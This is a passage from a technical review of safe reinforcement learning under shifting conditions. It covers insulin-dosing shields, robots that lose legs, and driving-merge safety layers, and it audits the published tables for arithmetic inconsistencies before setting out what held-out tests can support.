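In the breakdown by type, the seven algorithms that learned the task kept new patients in range 76.8% of the time without the shield and 83.0% with it. The training patient's figure without the shield was 85.8%, so the shield recovered about two-thirds of the loss. This doesn't show how much the safety gap between the training patient and new patients narrowed, because the shield might also have helped the training patient, and there is no shielded result for that patient.

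**Low and high glucose.** The choice of shield depends on which violations matter most. A simpler shield uses fixed rules, such as blocking insulin when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling. For new patients with type 1 diabetes, the results were:

| Agent and shield | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Time in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no shield | 12.4% | 0.3% | 81.7% |
| CPO, fixed rules | 1.8% | 7.1% | 82.7% |
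| CPO, predictive | 5.5% | 0.2% | 86.9% |
| PPO-Lag, no shield | 13.3% | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 3.5% | 14.2% | 73.2% |
| PPO-Lag, predictive | 4.0% | 2.4% | 85.8% |

Kwon and colleagues consider the fixed rules a failure because they replace low glucose with high glucose and usually worsen the overall risk index. Their predictive shield balances the two better. But if the safety limit were "glucose must not fall below 70", the fixed rules would perform best for both algorithms. People who have to choose a safety limit can't see this trade-off when a test publishes only time in range.

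In every run, the simulator blocked insulin when the glucose sensor read below 70, so even the agents tested without a shield had this basic protection.

For type 2 patients without a pump, the predictive shield reduced CPO's low-glucose events from 16.5% to 9.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 16.6 for the second figure. If that is the spread over the three trained agents, as in the paper's other tables, their individual results must be close to 0%, 0% and 29%, because none can be negative. Two of the agents would then have had almost no low-glucose events, and the third would have had them at nearly twice the unshielded average of 16.5%.

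The largest gain for patients without a pump was 11.8 points, for CRPO. Its reported standard deviation is 0.00, which is hard to explain if the gain is an average over three separately trained agents.

The paper proves a guarantee for a shield that rejects every action with a forecast below $70 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. If, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast is never more than $\varepsilon$ too high over the whole prediction period, then an action that passes the check keeps glucose at or above 70 with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This is because when the forecast is at most $\varepsilon$ too high, a forecast of at least $70 + \varepsilon$ means the true level is at least 70.

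The shield uses a margin of $\varepsilon = 10$ mg/dL, roughly twice the forecasting model's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL. But on an unseen test set, the average absolute error ranged from about 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes who use a pump to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes. A margin of 10 mg/dL is far too small for those children unless nearly all the errors come from forecasts that are too low. The guarantee is still correct, but the condition it depends on probably doesn't hold for the patients whose glucose is hardest to predict.

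The shield also pauses its forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range made it overreact. The fixed safety rules still apply, but a patient at 75 gets no protection from the forecasts.

For each age group, the researchers trained the shield's forecasting model on 15 days of simulated data and tested it on five further days. Because the data was split by day, the same patients could appear in both the training and test data. If any of the training data came from patients 2 to 10, the shield was trained on them even though the agent was not, and the recovery would be smaller for patients that neither had been trained on.

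For the main results, the researchers used a validation split to choose the strength of the shield's penalty. In a later test with patients who ignored some recommendations, they tried four strengths and reported the one with the highest time in range. Those results are probably a little too high because they tuned the strength on the test itself. With CPO and the shield, time in range was 83.4% when patients followed all the advice and 80.8% when they followed half of it.

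The seven algorithms that learned the task triggered the shield's check in 28–34% of decisions. The paper doesn't report the rate for the training patient, which would show whether new patients make the agents more dependent on the shield. The check also increases the running time of an evaluation from about 10 seconds to between 330 and 434 seconds. That may be acceptable for an agent that makes one decision every five minutes, but a merging car would need a much faster check.

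### Robots that lose and regain legs

Coursey and colleagues studied what happens when conditions change and later return. Their cheetah robot goes through eight stages of a million time steps each. It is intact in four, missing its back leg in two and its front leg in two. An ant robot follows the same sequence but loses two of its four legs at a time. Both earn reward for running forward and incur a cost of 1 at every step above a speed limit, 3.2 m/s for the cheetah and 2.6 m/s for the ant. The limit is the same in every stage.

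These agents keep learning throughout and are told when the task changes, so the test does not measure whether they can detect a change. The safety limit is also soft and applies on average.

To measure forgetting, the researchers compare the reward at the end of one visit to a task with the reward at the start of the next visit, and divide the difference by how much the agent had improved:

$$\text{normalized forgetting} = \frac{r_{\text{end of last visit}} - r_{\text{on return}}}{\left| r_{\text{end of last visit}} - r_{\text{at first}} \right|} .$$

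If reward rises from 500 to 2,000 during training and is 1,400 when the task returns, the agent has lost 600 of the 1,500 points it gained, and its score is 0.4. The main results, averaged over five seeds, were:

| Method | Aim | Cheetah reward | Cheetah forgetting | Cheetah cost | Ant forgetting | Ant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward only | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 0.02 | 9,181 |
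| CPO | Safety | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 0.30 | 886 |
| PPO-Lag | Safety | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 0.00 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | Safety | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 0.01 | 801 |
| PPO+EWC | Less forgetting | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 0.01 | 11,062 |
| Safe EWC | Both | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 0.05 | 312 |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to parameters that mattered in earlier tasks. The costs are totals accumulated during training. They are useful for comparing methods but don't show what share of steps or episodes broke the limit.

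Coursey and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental tension between staying within safety limits and avoiding forgetting. For the cheetah, CPO had a 93% lower safety cost than PPO but forgot more than twice as much. PPO+EWC forgot little for the ant but had the highest safety cost in the table.

The evidence for a general conflict between safety and retention is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The other two safe methods, CPPO-PID and PPO-Lag, fit that pattern less well. With the cheetah, CPPO-PID forgot no more than PPO+EWC and had about a tenth of its safety cost, and the paper acknowledges that CPPO-PID retained what it had learned. With the ant, PPO-Lag forgot the least of all the methods. CPO also uses a different underlying learning algorithm from the others, so some of its forgetting may have nothing to do with safety.

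The ant's low forgetting scores may also understate how much the agents forgot. Most methods were still improving near the end of the sequence, and skills learned with one set of legs helped with another. An agent that is improving overall can forget some of what it learned and still earn more reward when it returns to an earlier task.

Safe EWC, one of the paper's two new methods, combines the two aims by using the EWC penalty and subtracting five times the safety cost from the reward. It had the lowest cost with both robots, but its reward was 22% lower than PPO's with the cheetah and 18% lower with the ant. Its cost was clearly lower than those of the other safe methods with the ant. With the cheetah, its cost of 393 had a standard deviation of 452, so it can't be distinguished from CPO's 496.

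The second new method, CF-EWC, is meant to preserve safe behaviour by giving less weight to unsafe moments when choosing which parameters to protect. It hardly helped, with a cost for the cheetah of 6,294, compared with 6,423 for ordinary EWC. Protecting these parameters evidently did little to stop the agent from exceeding the limit when that earned more reward.

Another experiment moved Safe EWC's cost penalty from the reward to the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. Costs rose to 6,422.6, and every printed figure is identical to that of PPO+EWC, which has no safety penalty. The penalty probably had no effect, because the update treats a cost returned by the simulator as a constant, and adding a constant to a loss doesn't change which way the parameters move. The researchers suggest instead that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms.

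In the third benchmark, a robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence, with a coffee mug in the way each time. The sharper conflict here is between safety and completing the task. PPO succeeded 89% of the time with a total cost of about 112,000, and CPO succeeded 85% of the time with a cost of about 69,000. Safe EWC reduced the cost to about 25,000 but succeeded only 14% of the time. Its forgetting score was also low, at 0.07, but an agent that rarely completes the task has little to forget. Costs varied so much (PPO's standard deviation was about 246,000) that only the broad pattern is reliable.

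All these forgetting scores measure reward or success. For a safety test, the more direct measure would be

$$\text{forgetting of the limit} = c_{\text{on return}} - c_{\text{end of last visit}} ,$$

where $c$ is the average cost per episode. If the merging car has one violating step per merge at the end of winter and four at the start of the next winter, it has forgotten three steps' worth of safety. Coursey and colleagues plot the cost around some task changes, which is how they found CPO's spikes in the mug experiment, but they don't turn it into a score for each method.

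Most of this evidence is about changes the agent has seen before, because each injury or task comes back. The first encounter with each change, such as the first time the cheetah loses a leg, does in principle test an adapting agent under unseen change, but the published totals combine first encounters with later ones. The researchers also tuned the continual-learning methods partly on the first new task, so the first change was not held out for those methods. They tuned the safe methods only on the intact robots.

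### An early test with familiar disturbances

Chen and colleagues tested safe adaptation in 2021, when few studies combined safety limits with changing environments. Their method, CASRL, uses two models to predict what happens next. The first learns from a simulator with one fixed setting. The second learns the first model's errors in other settings, and it estimates the current setting from the episode so far. A planner then compares action sequences and penalizes any that either model predicts to be unsafe.

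The check by the first model is useful early in training, when the second model is still unreliable, even though the first model does not account for the current disturbance. In the experiments, adding this check greatly reduced violations with little loss of reward.

In a task where the agent swings up a pole on a cart, the initial model was trained with a 0.6 m pole and with the cart and pole each weighing 0.6 kg. The agent then adapted to new values drawn between 0.2 and 1.0 at the start of each episode. CASRL had fewer safety violations and earned more reward than MAML, a meta-learning method that updates its network as it acts. The advantage was larger in the other task, in which a robot arm brings medicine to a patient's mouth. Chen and colleagues suggest that MAML did worse because updating a large network at every step can be unstable and because the MAML version did not estimate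 its own uncertainty.

In the medicine task, violations jumped early in training, when the arm learned to reach the patient. Before that, it was too far away to cause any.

The paper describes these environments as unseen, but the final test draws its settings from the same range as the adaptive training, which makes them seen conditions under this report's definitions. The settings also change only between episodes, and CASRL starts each episode with an empty record, so the test after training is close to a series of fixed contexts. There is good evidence that CASRL can quickly identify a familiar kind of disturbance, but it is unknown how it would respond if the pole's weight changed mid-swing.

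### Hidden physics outside the training range

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) comes closer to testing agents under unseen changing conditions. Gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction vary from one episode to the next for its simulated robots, Point and Car. The agent has to infer the hidden values as it moves. The test values lie between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, which is below or above the training range.

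The design has several strengths. Each trained agent faces 100 episodes, each with its own physics. If the physics are drawn independently and no episode contained a violation, the zero-failure formula would give 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of episodes contain a violation. The evaluation also measures how often the shield's safety check fails and includes comparison agents that receive the true hidden values.

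The test's main weakness is that it adds obstacles and changes the physics at the same time. A higher violation rate could come from slippery ground, a more crowded course, or both. Testing the agents with familiar physics and extra obstacles, and again with new physics and the original number of obstacles, would separate these effects. The comparison agents alone can't do this. If they trained only in the original range, they show how much knowing the physics helps, but not whether any agent could drive safely on the crowded course.

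The physics also stays fixed within each episode, so for a frozen agent this is a batch of new but stationary contexts.

### Which conditions the evidence covers

Moeini and colleagues' SCARED agent adapts to hidden obstacles that stay in place, which adds to the evidence on unseen but fixed contexts. Two driving studies report results for unseen changing traffic, but it is unclear whether their designers held that traffic out.

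These studies provide the least evidence about unseen changes in the middle of an episode. The diabetes simulator could be used to test such changes without much extra work. A tester could reduce each new patient's insulin sensitivity on the fourth day of the week, rerun the same week without the change, and compare the two runs over the hours after the change. The cheetah could also lose a leg while running, in a test that uses an injury kept out of training and tuning.

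| Condition | Studies | Main limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seen values, fixed | Kwon and colleagues (training patients) | One patient for each age group and diabetes type |
| Unseen values, fixed | Kwon and colleagues (new patients); Moeini and colleagues | No agent trained on the new patients for comparison; no safety gap measured for SCARED |
| Seen, changing between episodes | Chen and colleagues; Coursey and colleagues (return visits) | Settings drawn from the training range; task changes announced |
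| Unseen, changing between episodes | *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*; Coursey and colleagues (first encounters) | Extra obstacles added along with new physics; first encounters not reported separately |
| Seen, changing within an episode | Kwon and colleagues (daily cycle only) | Effect of the cycle not measured separately |
| Unseen, changing within an episode | None with a clear hold-out | – |
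| Unseen and changing, hold-out uncertain | The two driving studies | Unclear what the designers kept out of training and tuning |

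## Checking two published results step by step

The two driving studies with an uncertain hold-out are 2026 preprints by Timofey Tomashevskiy of McMaster University. Each puts a safety layer around an ordinary learning agent and reports far fewer unsafe events in changing traffic with the layer. That difference holds up in the checks below, most of which need only the printed tables and a calculator. The results for unseen conditions are much harder to confirm.

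Both studies use merge-v0, a task in the open-source driving simulator highway-env. Tomashevskiy describes the agent's car as merging onto a highway. According to *Merge*, the simulator's page on the task, the car starts on the highway and has to keep up its speed while making room for vehicles from the ramp. Unless he modified the task, his results are about letting other drivers merge.

### How LILAC+ sets its limits

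LILAC+ (May 2026) is the method from Tomashevskiy's work on adaptive constraints. At each step, it uses the current context and a forecast of upcoming contexts to set three kinds of limit. Context limits set thresholds for the gap in front, the merging gap, the time to collision and the closing speed. Adaptation-speed limits tighten those thresholds when conditions seem likely to change faster than the agent can adapt. Budget limits spread the remaining safety budget over the remaining steps. If the agent's proposed action breaks any limit, LILAC+ substitutes an action that satisfies them all or uses a conservative fallback.

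The budget limit on the cost of a single step is

$$\tau_t = \frac{B_t}{N_t} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha R_t + \beta \max(0,\ \rho_t - 1)} ,$$

where $B_t$ is the remaining budget, $N_t$ the number of steps left, $R_t$ the predicted risk, and $\rho_t$ the adaptation speed that the forecast requires divided by the speed the agent can achieve. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the layer reacts. (The paper's formula also adds a tiny constant to $N_t$ to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose a budget of 2 remains for 40 steps, which is 0.05 per step. With a risk of 1, a ratio of 1.5 and both weights at 1, the limit drops to 0.02. If the cost of a step can only be 0 or 1, both limits forbid every violating action, so the calculation makes a difference only when the cost is graded, for example by how short the gap is.

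The paper's definition of the ratio $\rho_t$ has a problem because it divides a speed by a distance. The required speed is the distance between the current and forecast contexts, divided by the number of steps in the forecast. The achievable speed is the largest recent change of context from which the layer recovered without a fallback, and it is not divided by time. Suppose the forecast is a change of size 2 over 10 steps, and the largest change the agent has handled had size 1. The required speed and the ratio are then both 0.2, so nothing tightens, although the coming change is twice as large as any the agent has handled. The code may compute the ratio differently.

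### What the LILAC+ table reports

The main results are averages over 30 runs from ten random seeds, with standard deviations:

| Method | Violating steps | Reward | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 165.10 ± 15.05 | 177.56 ± 8.87 | 1,857 ± 155 |
| Fixed limits | 4.76 ± 0.09 | 119.48 ± 2.74 | 2,024 ± 43 |
| Adaptive limits (LILAC+) | 1.55 ± 0.01 | 109.70 ± 1.21 | 1,913 ± 30 |

Fixed limits alone remove 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removes two-thirds of the rest, for a total reduction of 99%. Tomashevskiy calls its reward competitive given the gain in safety. The reward is 8% lower than with fixed limits and 38% lower than with no limits.

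Going from no limits to fixed limits reduces reward by about 0.36 points for each violation avoided, and going from fixed to adaptive limits reduces it by about 3.0. The second change may still be worthwhile if violations are dangerous, but these figures don't show whether adapting the limits is what helped. Stricter fixed limits might also have prevented more violations while giving up 8% of the reward. To find out, a tester could run fixed limits at several levels of strictness and compare LILAC+ with the version that earns the same reward.

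The clearance figures support adaptation. The agent with fixed limits kept more clearance overall but had three times as many violations, as one would expect if LILAC+ leaves space where the traffic requires it. The unit of the clearance figures is unclear. An average gap of nearly two kilometres is implausible in merging traffic, so the figure is presumably a total over many steps.

The paper doesn't give the length of the evaluation, which is needed to turn the counts into rates. The agent without limits averaged 165.10 violating steps, so the evaluation must have lasted at least 165 steps. If all three methods ran for the same number of steps, the violation rate of LILAC+ is at most $1.55/165.10$, or about 0.9% of steps.

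### Which condition the table covers

Tomashevskiy defines all three test conditions, but the main table covers only one test, C8, which has strong changes. Tomashevskiy doesn't say whether those changes were seen or unseen, and no table separates the three conditions, so a reader can't calculate a safety gap.

The paper also does not list the values or patterns held out. The main text gives the changing settings as traffic density, aggressiveness and sensor noise, while an appendix gives density, relative speed and how much the distances between vehicles vary. Readers can't tell whether a held-out shift meant denser traffic, a new combination or a new order of familiar contexts.

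Even if C8 was unseen, the detector reads the context from the simulator, so the test leaves out most of the detection lag. It is also unclear whether the agent was frozen, because the published procedure updates the policy, detector and predictor after every step, and the description of the evaluation doesn't specify whether these updates stop.

### A spread that is too small

The paper defines the violation count as the number of time steps with a violation, so each run should produce a whole number. Whole numbers that average 1.55 have the smallest possible spread when 45% of them are 1 and 55% are 2. Their standard deviation is then

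$$\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55} \approx 0.50 .$$

The table gives a spread of 0.01, about fifty times too small. The average of 1.55 is also impossible, because thirty whole numbers would have to add up to 46.5. The nearest possible averages are $46/30 = 1.53$ and $47/30 = 1.57$. The row for fixed limits fails both checks too, since its spread should be at least 0.43 and the nearest possible averages are 4.73 and 4.77. The row without limits passes both checks.

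The ± may be a standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. The standard deviation would then be $0.01 \times \sqrt{30} \approx 0.05$, which is still far below 0.50.

The value for each run must therefore itself be an average, which the paper doesn't describe. If it is an average over independent episodes whose counts vary by at least 0.50, a spread of 0.01 between runs requires about $(0.50/0.01)^2 = 2{,}500$ episodes per run, which a simulator can produce. Alternatively, the runs may have shared most of their random events. They would then be nearly copies of one another, and 30 runs would give little more information than one.

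None of this reverses the ranking. As long as Tomashevskiy averaged all three methods in the same way, 165, 4.76 and 1.55 remain very different numbers. But the small spread doesn't show that the result is precise, particularly since Tomashevskiy doesn't report how many different traffic sequences the runs covered.

Tomashevskiy acknowledges some other limitations, restricting his claims to simulated merging with controlled changes and asking for comparisons with stronger safe learning methods. He also reports that the full combination of limits had fewer violations than partial ones, and that the layer still worked with another learning algorithm. Those results appear only in a figure, without a table of values to check.

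### How the forecasting study works

In the other preprint, Tomashevskiy's September 2026 study of forecast constraints, the context stays fixed within an episode and may switch before the next one. The method infers the context from the first moments of an episode and forecasts the contexts of later episodes. A calibration step widens each forecast into a range that should contain the true context with a chosen probability. Another model predicts how little clearance the car might have over the next few steps. The safety layer then simulates many possible sequences of steering, throttle and braking, discards those that would leave too little clearance in the worst context within the range, and picks the smoothest remaining sequence that makes good progress. If none passes, the car takes its fallback action. The study proves a conditional guarantee for this safety layer.

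The experiments vary $p_{\text{stay}}$, the probability that the context carries over to the next episode. At 1.0 it never changes, and at 0.5 it changes before every second episode on average. The collision rates, averaged over three seeds, were:

| $p_{\text{stay}}$ | DQN, layer off | DQN, layer on | PPO, layer off | PPO, layer on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.55% | 0.21% | 5.44% | 0.21% |
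| 0.95 | 9.34% | 0.12% | 5.72% | 0.28% |
| 0.85 | 9.90% | 0.74% | 10.95% | 0.31% |
| 0.70 | 18.83% | 0.20% | 16.21% | 0.21% |
| 0.50 | 19.12% | 0.95% | 16.56% | 0.20% |

The layer prevented at least 92% of collisions in every setting, and reward was higher with it in eight of the ten comparisons. However, switching still reduced reward with the layer on, by 45% for DQN and 36% for PPO when $p_{\text{stay}}$ dropped from 1.0 to 0.5.

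At $p_{\text{stay}} = 0.70$, the study also compares partial versions of the layer, averaged over the two algorithms:

| Version | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Constraint based on context only | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| With forecasts, without calibration | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 |

A fixed constraint removes 62% of collisions in this study, compared with 97% of violations in the LILAC+ test. The measures differ, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the fixed constraint clearly left more room here for adaptive limits to improve safety. Forecasting, the idea behind the study, makes the smallest difference. Adding it lowers the collision rate by 0.7 percentage points, and calibrating the forecasts lowers it by another 1.8. The table doesn't show how much the results varied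 between the three seeds, so the 0.7-point drop could be chance.

### What the forecasting study held out

According to the description of the experiments, model selection and tuning used values of $p_{\text{stay}}$ down to 0.85, and 0.70 and 0.50 counted as "out-of-training" intensities. On that reading, the average collision rate without the layer rises from 9.0% at 0.95 and 0.85 to 17.7% at 0.70 and 0.50, a safety gap of 8.7 percentage points. With the layer, the gap is about 0.03 points.

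However, the caption of the full results table describes it as a "training summary". If Tomashevskiy trained agents at 0.70 and 0.50 and recorded their collisions during training, the agents had already experienced those conditions, which were new only to the people choosing the hyperparameters.

The collision rates without the layer also suggest that the agents were learning during the measurement. Episode order does not affect a frozen agent, so if each switch picked a different context at random from the same list, a frozen agent's expected collision rate over many episodes would be the same whether $p_{\text{stay}}$ was 0.95 or 0.50. But the DQN agent's rate was twice as high at 0.50. Learning could explain this. So could switches that favoured difficult contexts, or a short test, since 100 episodes at 0.95 include only about five switches.

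At most, the frequency of switching was new. The description doesn't mention any traffic contexts kept out of training, so the two lower values would test an unseen switching pattern with contexts the agent had already seen.

The study also uses three road layouts, highway, intersection and racetrack, as another kind of hold-out. The layer reduced collisions on all three, and Tomashevskiy presents this as a stress test rather than evidence that the method transfers everywhere. It is unclear from the description whether he retrained the agents on each layout. If he did, only the layer's design was tested on unfamiliar layouts, because the agents had already trained on them.

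### A summary row that does not match

The summary of all four layouts averages the collision rates over both algorithms and all values of $p_{\text{stay}}$. For merging, that means averaging the ten rates with the layer off and the ten with it on in the detailed table above:

| | Layer off | Layer on |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the detailed merging results | 11.76% | 0.34% |
| Summary row for merging | 14.76% | 1.88% |
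| Summary row for highway | 11.76% | 0.34% |

The detailed results match the highway row to two decimal places. The merging row's 1.88% can't be a weighted average of the detailed results, because the highest of the ten rates with the layer on is 0.95%. The study contains no explanation for the mismatch.

Another paper points the same way. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tested a different safety layer, CPSS, which turns the remaining safety budget into a limit on each action. He used DQN agents on the same four layouts, under four levels of change. Here are the collision rates beside those of the forecasting study, with the levels matched in order of strength:

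| Level of change | Forecasting study, "merge" (off / on) | CPSS, highway (off / on) | CPSS, merge (off / on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($p_{\text{stay}}$ 1.00) | 5.55% / 0.21% | 5.00% / 0.20% | 10.00% / 0.05% |
| Mild (0.95) | 9.34% / 0.12% | 9.30% / 0.13% | 12.31% / 0.84% |
| Average (0.85) | 9.90% / 0.74% | 9.90% / 0.75% | 19.92% / 1.91% |
| High (0.50) | 19.12% / 0.95% | 10.00% / 0.95% | 2.54% / 1.98% |

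Except for the last rate without a layer, the forecasting study's merging results are close to the CPSS results for highway-env's highway layout, a multilane road with no ramp. The minimum distances agree to within about 0.2.

The simplest explanation is that highway results were mislabelled as merging results. In that case, the comparison of partial versions is also mislabelled, because its first and last rows are averages of the detailed results at 0.70. But mislabelling wouldn't explain why two different safety layers had almost the same collision rates.

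The CPSS paper can't settle the matter because its merging results look wrong. Without the layer, the collision rates under mild, average and high change are 0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254, and the minimum distances are 12.31, 19.92 and 25.41. These measures are unrelated, so their digits should not match. The standard deviations are also identical for collisions, proximity risk and distance. This looks like a copying error, and finding out which numbers are right would require the original run records.

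The forecasting study's spreads are also suspiciously small. With the layer on and no switching, the DQN collision rate is 0.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.005 percentage points across seeds. If the rate is the share of episodes with a collision, and episodes are independent, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$ for a true rate $p$ and $N$ episodes. A spread of 0.005 points would normally require about 840,000 episodes per seed. With the layer off, the collision rate is 5.55% and the spread is 0.28 points, which would require only about 6,700. Three seeds can agree this closely by luck in one setting, but the spread is 0.01 points or less in all ten settings with the layer on.

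Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the experiments vary how often the context switches but don't isolate which part of the context changes. He leaves stronger baselines, larger comparisons of the components, and data on forecast quality to future work.

### A checklist for readers

The same checks work for most papers that report safety under changing conditions:

1. Find the table row behind the main claim and decide whether its context was fixed or changing, and seen or unseen. If the paper doesn't say, don't count it as unseen.
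2. Write down what the designers held out (values, patterns of change or layouts) and whether they kept it out of training, tuning or both.
3. List everything the agent and its safety layer receive, and look for information that only a simulator could supply.
4. Check whether the agent was learning while the researchers counted violations.
5. Find the unit of a violation and the length of the test, and convert counts to rates.
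6. Compare the method with the simplest safeguard in the paper, at a similar level of reward.
7. Recalculate each average from the detailed results. An average must lie between the smallest and largest values that went into it.
8. Check the spreads. If whole-number counts have an average with fractional part $f$, their standard deviation can't be below $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$.
9. Count the trained agents, contexts and schedules of change separately from the runs.
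10. Look up the task in the simulator's documentation, and compare the numbers with other papers that use it.

Items 7 and 8 take a few minutes and can show that a table is wrong, though they can't show how it went wrong.

### What the two results still support

LILAC+ is good evidence that a safety layer can prevent nearly all violations in simulated traffic with strong changes, provided the layer knows the current context. It is reasonable evidence that adaptive limits prevent more violations than one set of fixed limits, though they reduce reward somewhat. It doesn't establish how safe the agent is in unseen changing conditions. The submission includes an archive with code and settings for test C8, which may show which contexts were used in training and how the runs were averaged.

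The forecasting study supports a similar claim about collisions when the context is fixed within each episode. The reduction in collisions exceeds 90% at every switching frequency, and even the unexplained summary row for merging shows 87%. The evidence that context-based constraints work better than a fixed one is also fairly strong, since the collision rate falls from 6.72% to 2.74%, though the road layout used in that comparison is uncertain. The near-zero safety gap would be the most interesting result in either paper, but it depends on a hold-out that the table's caption puts in doubt. To test it properly, Tomashevskiy could freeze agents trained at 0.85 and above, run them at 0.70 and 0.50 on a published list of switches, and include some traffic contexts absent from all agents' training.

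## What a held-out split can and cannot support

If Tomashevskiy ran that test and the safety gap stayed near zero, he could conclude that the layer worked under two unfamiliar switching frequencies and in a few new traffic contexts. Claiming that the car is safe at every traffic density, on every kind of road, or around real drivers would still require assumptions that the split doesn't test.

### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

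| Claim | What it assumes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe in these test contexts | The test counts true violations, and the agent in the claim is the one in the test | Enough episodes in each context |
| 2. Safe in new contexts drawn the same way | The tester drew the contexts at random from a defined population | Enough independent contexts, each used for only one final test |
| 3. Safe throughout a stated range | Risk doesn't rise sharply between the tested values | Closely spaced tests with a limit on how fast risk can change, a physical argument, or a proof |
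| 4. Safe under new patterns of change | Responses to simple changes predict responses to complicated ones | Held-out schedules, and evidence that the agent recovers fully between changes |
| 5. Safe in another environment | Whatever keeps the agent safe works the same way there | Tests in several environments without retraining |
| 6. Safe in deployment | The tests covered the conditions that matter in use, and those conditions persist | Staged deployment with monitoring, in addition to the tests |

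The order reflects how much a tester has to assume, and a later claim doesn't always imply an earlier one. For example, a car can be safe enough in deployment but dangerous at one density within its stated range, if that density rarely occurs.

Claim 2 and every later claim require some assumption. Kirk and colleagues think it is almost certainly impossible to prove anything about performance in new contexts from the definition of a contextual decision process alone. They don't prove this, but it is easy to invent a new context where good training performance doesn't carry over. For example, on a road where the brake pedal makes the car accelerate, what the agent has learned about braking is wrong.

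A held-out split best supports the first two claims. The zero-failure bound applies to claim 2, but even there the test can be easy. In one common design, the agent trains on nearly all of a generator's levels, with only a few random seeds held out. Kirk and colleagues consider this a weak test of generalisation that detects little beyond memorisation. They still recommend it as the standard for all reinforcement learning, because the older practice of testing in the training environment doesn't detect even memorisation.

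### From tested values to a whole range

Passing at randomly sampled contexts limits the share of contexts that could fail, but claim 3 is about every context. Suppose the car passes at 59 densities drawn at random between 30 and 45 vehicles per kilometre. Up to 5% of the range could still fail. Those failures could all lie in a single band 0.75 vehicles per kilometre wide, and the test would not show where that band is.

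To fill the gaps, the tester needs a limit on how fast risk can change. If the violation rate changes by at most $K$ percentage points for each extra vehicle per kilometre, and the tested densities are $h$ apart, then between two tested densities

$$v \le v_{\text{tested}} + \frac{Kh}{2} ,$$

where $v_{\text{tested}}$ is the higher of the two measured rates. With rates of 3% at densities of 30, 35, 40 and 45, the car meets a 5% limit throughout the range if $K$ is at most 0.8. The measurements alone can't establish this value, since a narrow spike at 37 would leave all four of them unchanged. The number of tests also grows quickly. Four values for each of six settings make 4,096 contexts.

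**Physical arguments.** Physics sometimes provides the missing limit. Braking distance always decreases as friction increases, so at 25 m/s the 131 m gap from the earlier example is enough for every friction coefficient from 0.3 upwards, including untested values.

But the calculation assumed a level road. On a 6% downhill slope, the stopping distance at a friction coefficient of 0.3 rises to about 158 m, and the car would still be travelling at about 11 m/s when it reached the obstacle. A physical argument covers every value of one setting only if its assumptions about the other settings hold.

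Kwon and colleagues' diabetes shield has a safeguard of this kind. It recommends emergency carbohydrates whatever its forecasting model predicts, so this rule doesn't depend on how well the model generalises to a new patient. The rule still needs an accurate glucose reading, and the carbohydrates must act before glucose falls to the severe level of 54 mg/dL.

**Formal verification** can cover every state and context in a mathematical model of the task, including values that testing would skip. Kwon and colleagues note that shields have typically relied on formal logic or known dynamics to identify safe actions, which limits their use where the dynamics are uncertain. For the merging car, a proof might cover every density from 30 to 45 if no other driver brakes harder than 8 m/s². Measurements would be needed to check whether real drivers stay within that limit.

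In a targeted search for failures, one repeatable failure at a density of 37 disproves the safety claim for the whole range, though no number of successes could prove it. It makes sense to search before attempting a proof, because a counterexample, if there is one, is usually much quicker to find. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret, because it may only mean that the search was poor.

### New changes, new environments and real roads

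There are far more patterns of change than contexts. With four traffic contexts and a 40-step merge, there are 468 ways for traffic to change exactly once, 26,676 ways for it to change twice, and nearly a million ways for it to change three times. A held-out test will include a tiny fraction of these patterns.

A tester needs fewer tests if the agent recovers fully after each change. Suppose the car always returns to normal within 10 steps, and changes come at least 10 steps apart. The tester can then treat a long sequence as a series of single changes, and test each of the 12 possible switches between contexts at different stages of the merge. This doesn't work when changes come faster than the car recovers, and it can also fail for an agent with memory. If the last change left the car's detector quicker to raise alarms, the car hasn't fully recovered, even if it seems to be driving normally.

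For claim 5, the sample size is the number of environments. The three extra road layouts in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* count as at most three observations. They also come from one simulator, so an error in how it models other drivers could affect all three.

This problem is hardest when an agent moves from simulation to reality. Designers can't tell from the simulator alone whether reality resembles any of the training conditions, no matter how widely they vary those conditions.

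At some point the evidence has to come from real use, in stages. A company might start with a safety driver on one slip road in dry weather, and add roads and weather only after a fixed number of merges without a collision. By the zero-failure calculation, 3,000 such merges would put an upper bound of 0.1% on the collision rate, if the merges were independent and the next stage resembled the last. A bound of one in a million would take about three million merges. The early stages therefore can't rule out rare disasters. They are meant to reveal common problems while a safety driver can still take over.

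Monitoring also has a lag. If a fleet makes 10,000 merges a week and the company reviews its data weekly, then when the collision rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the fleet will have about ten collisions instead of one before anyone notices. Shield interventions are more frequent than collisions, so they can give an earlier warning. The company should decide in advance at what intervention rate it would return the fleet to an earlier stage.

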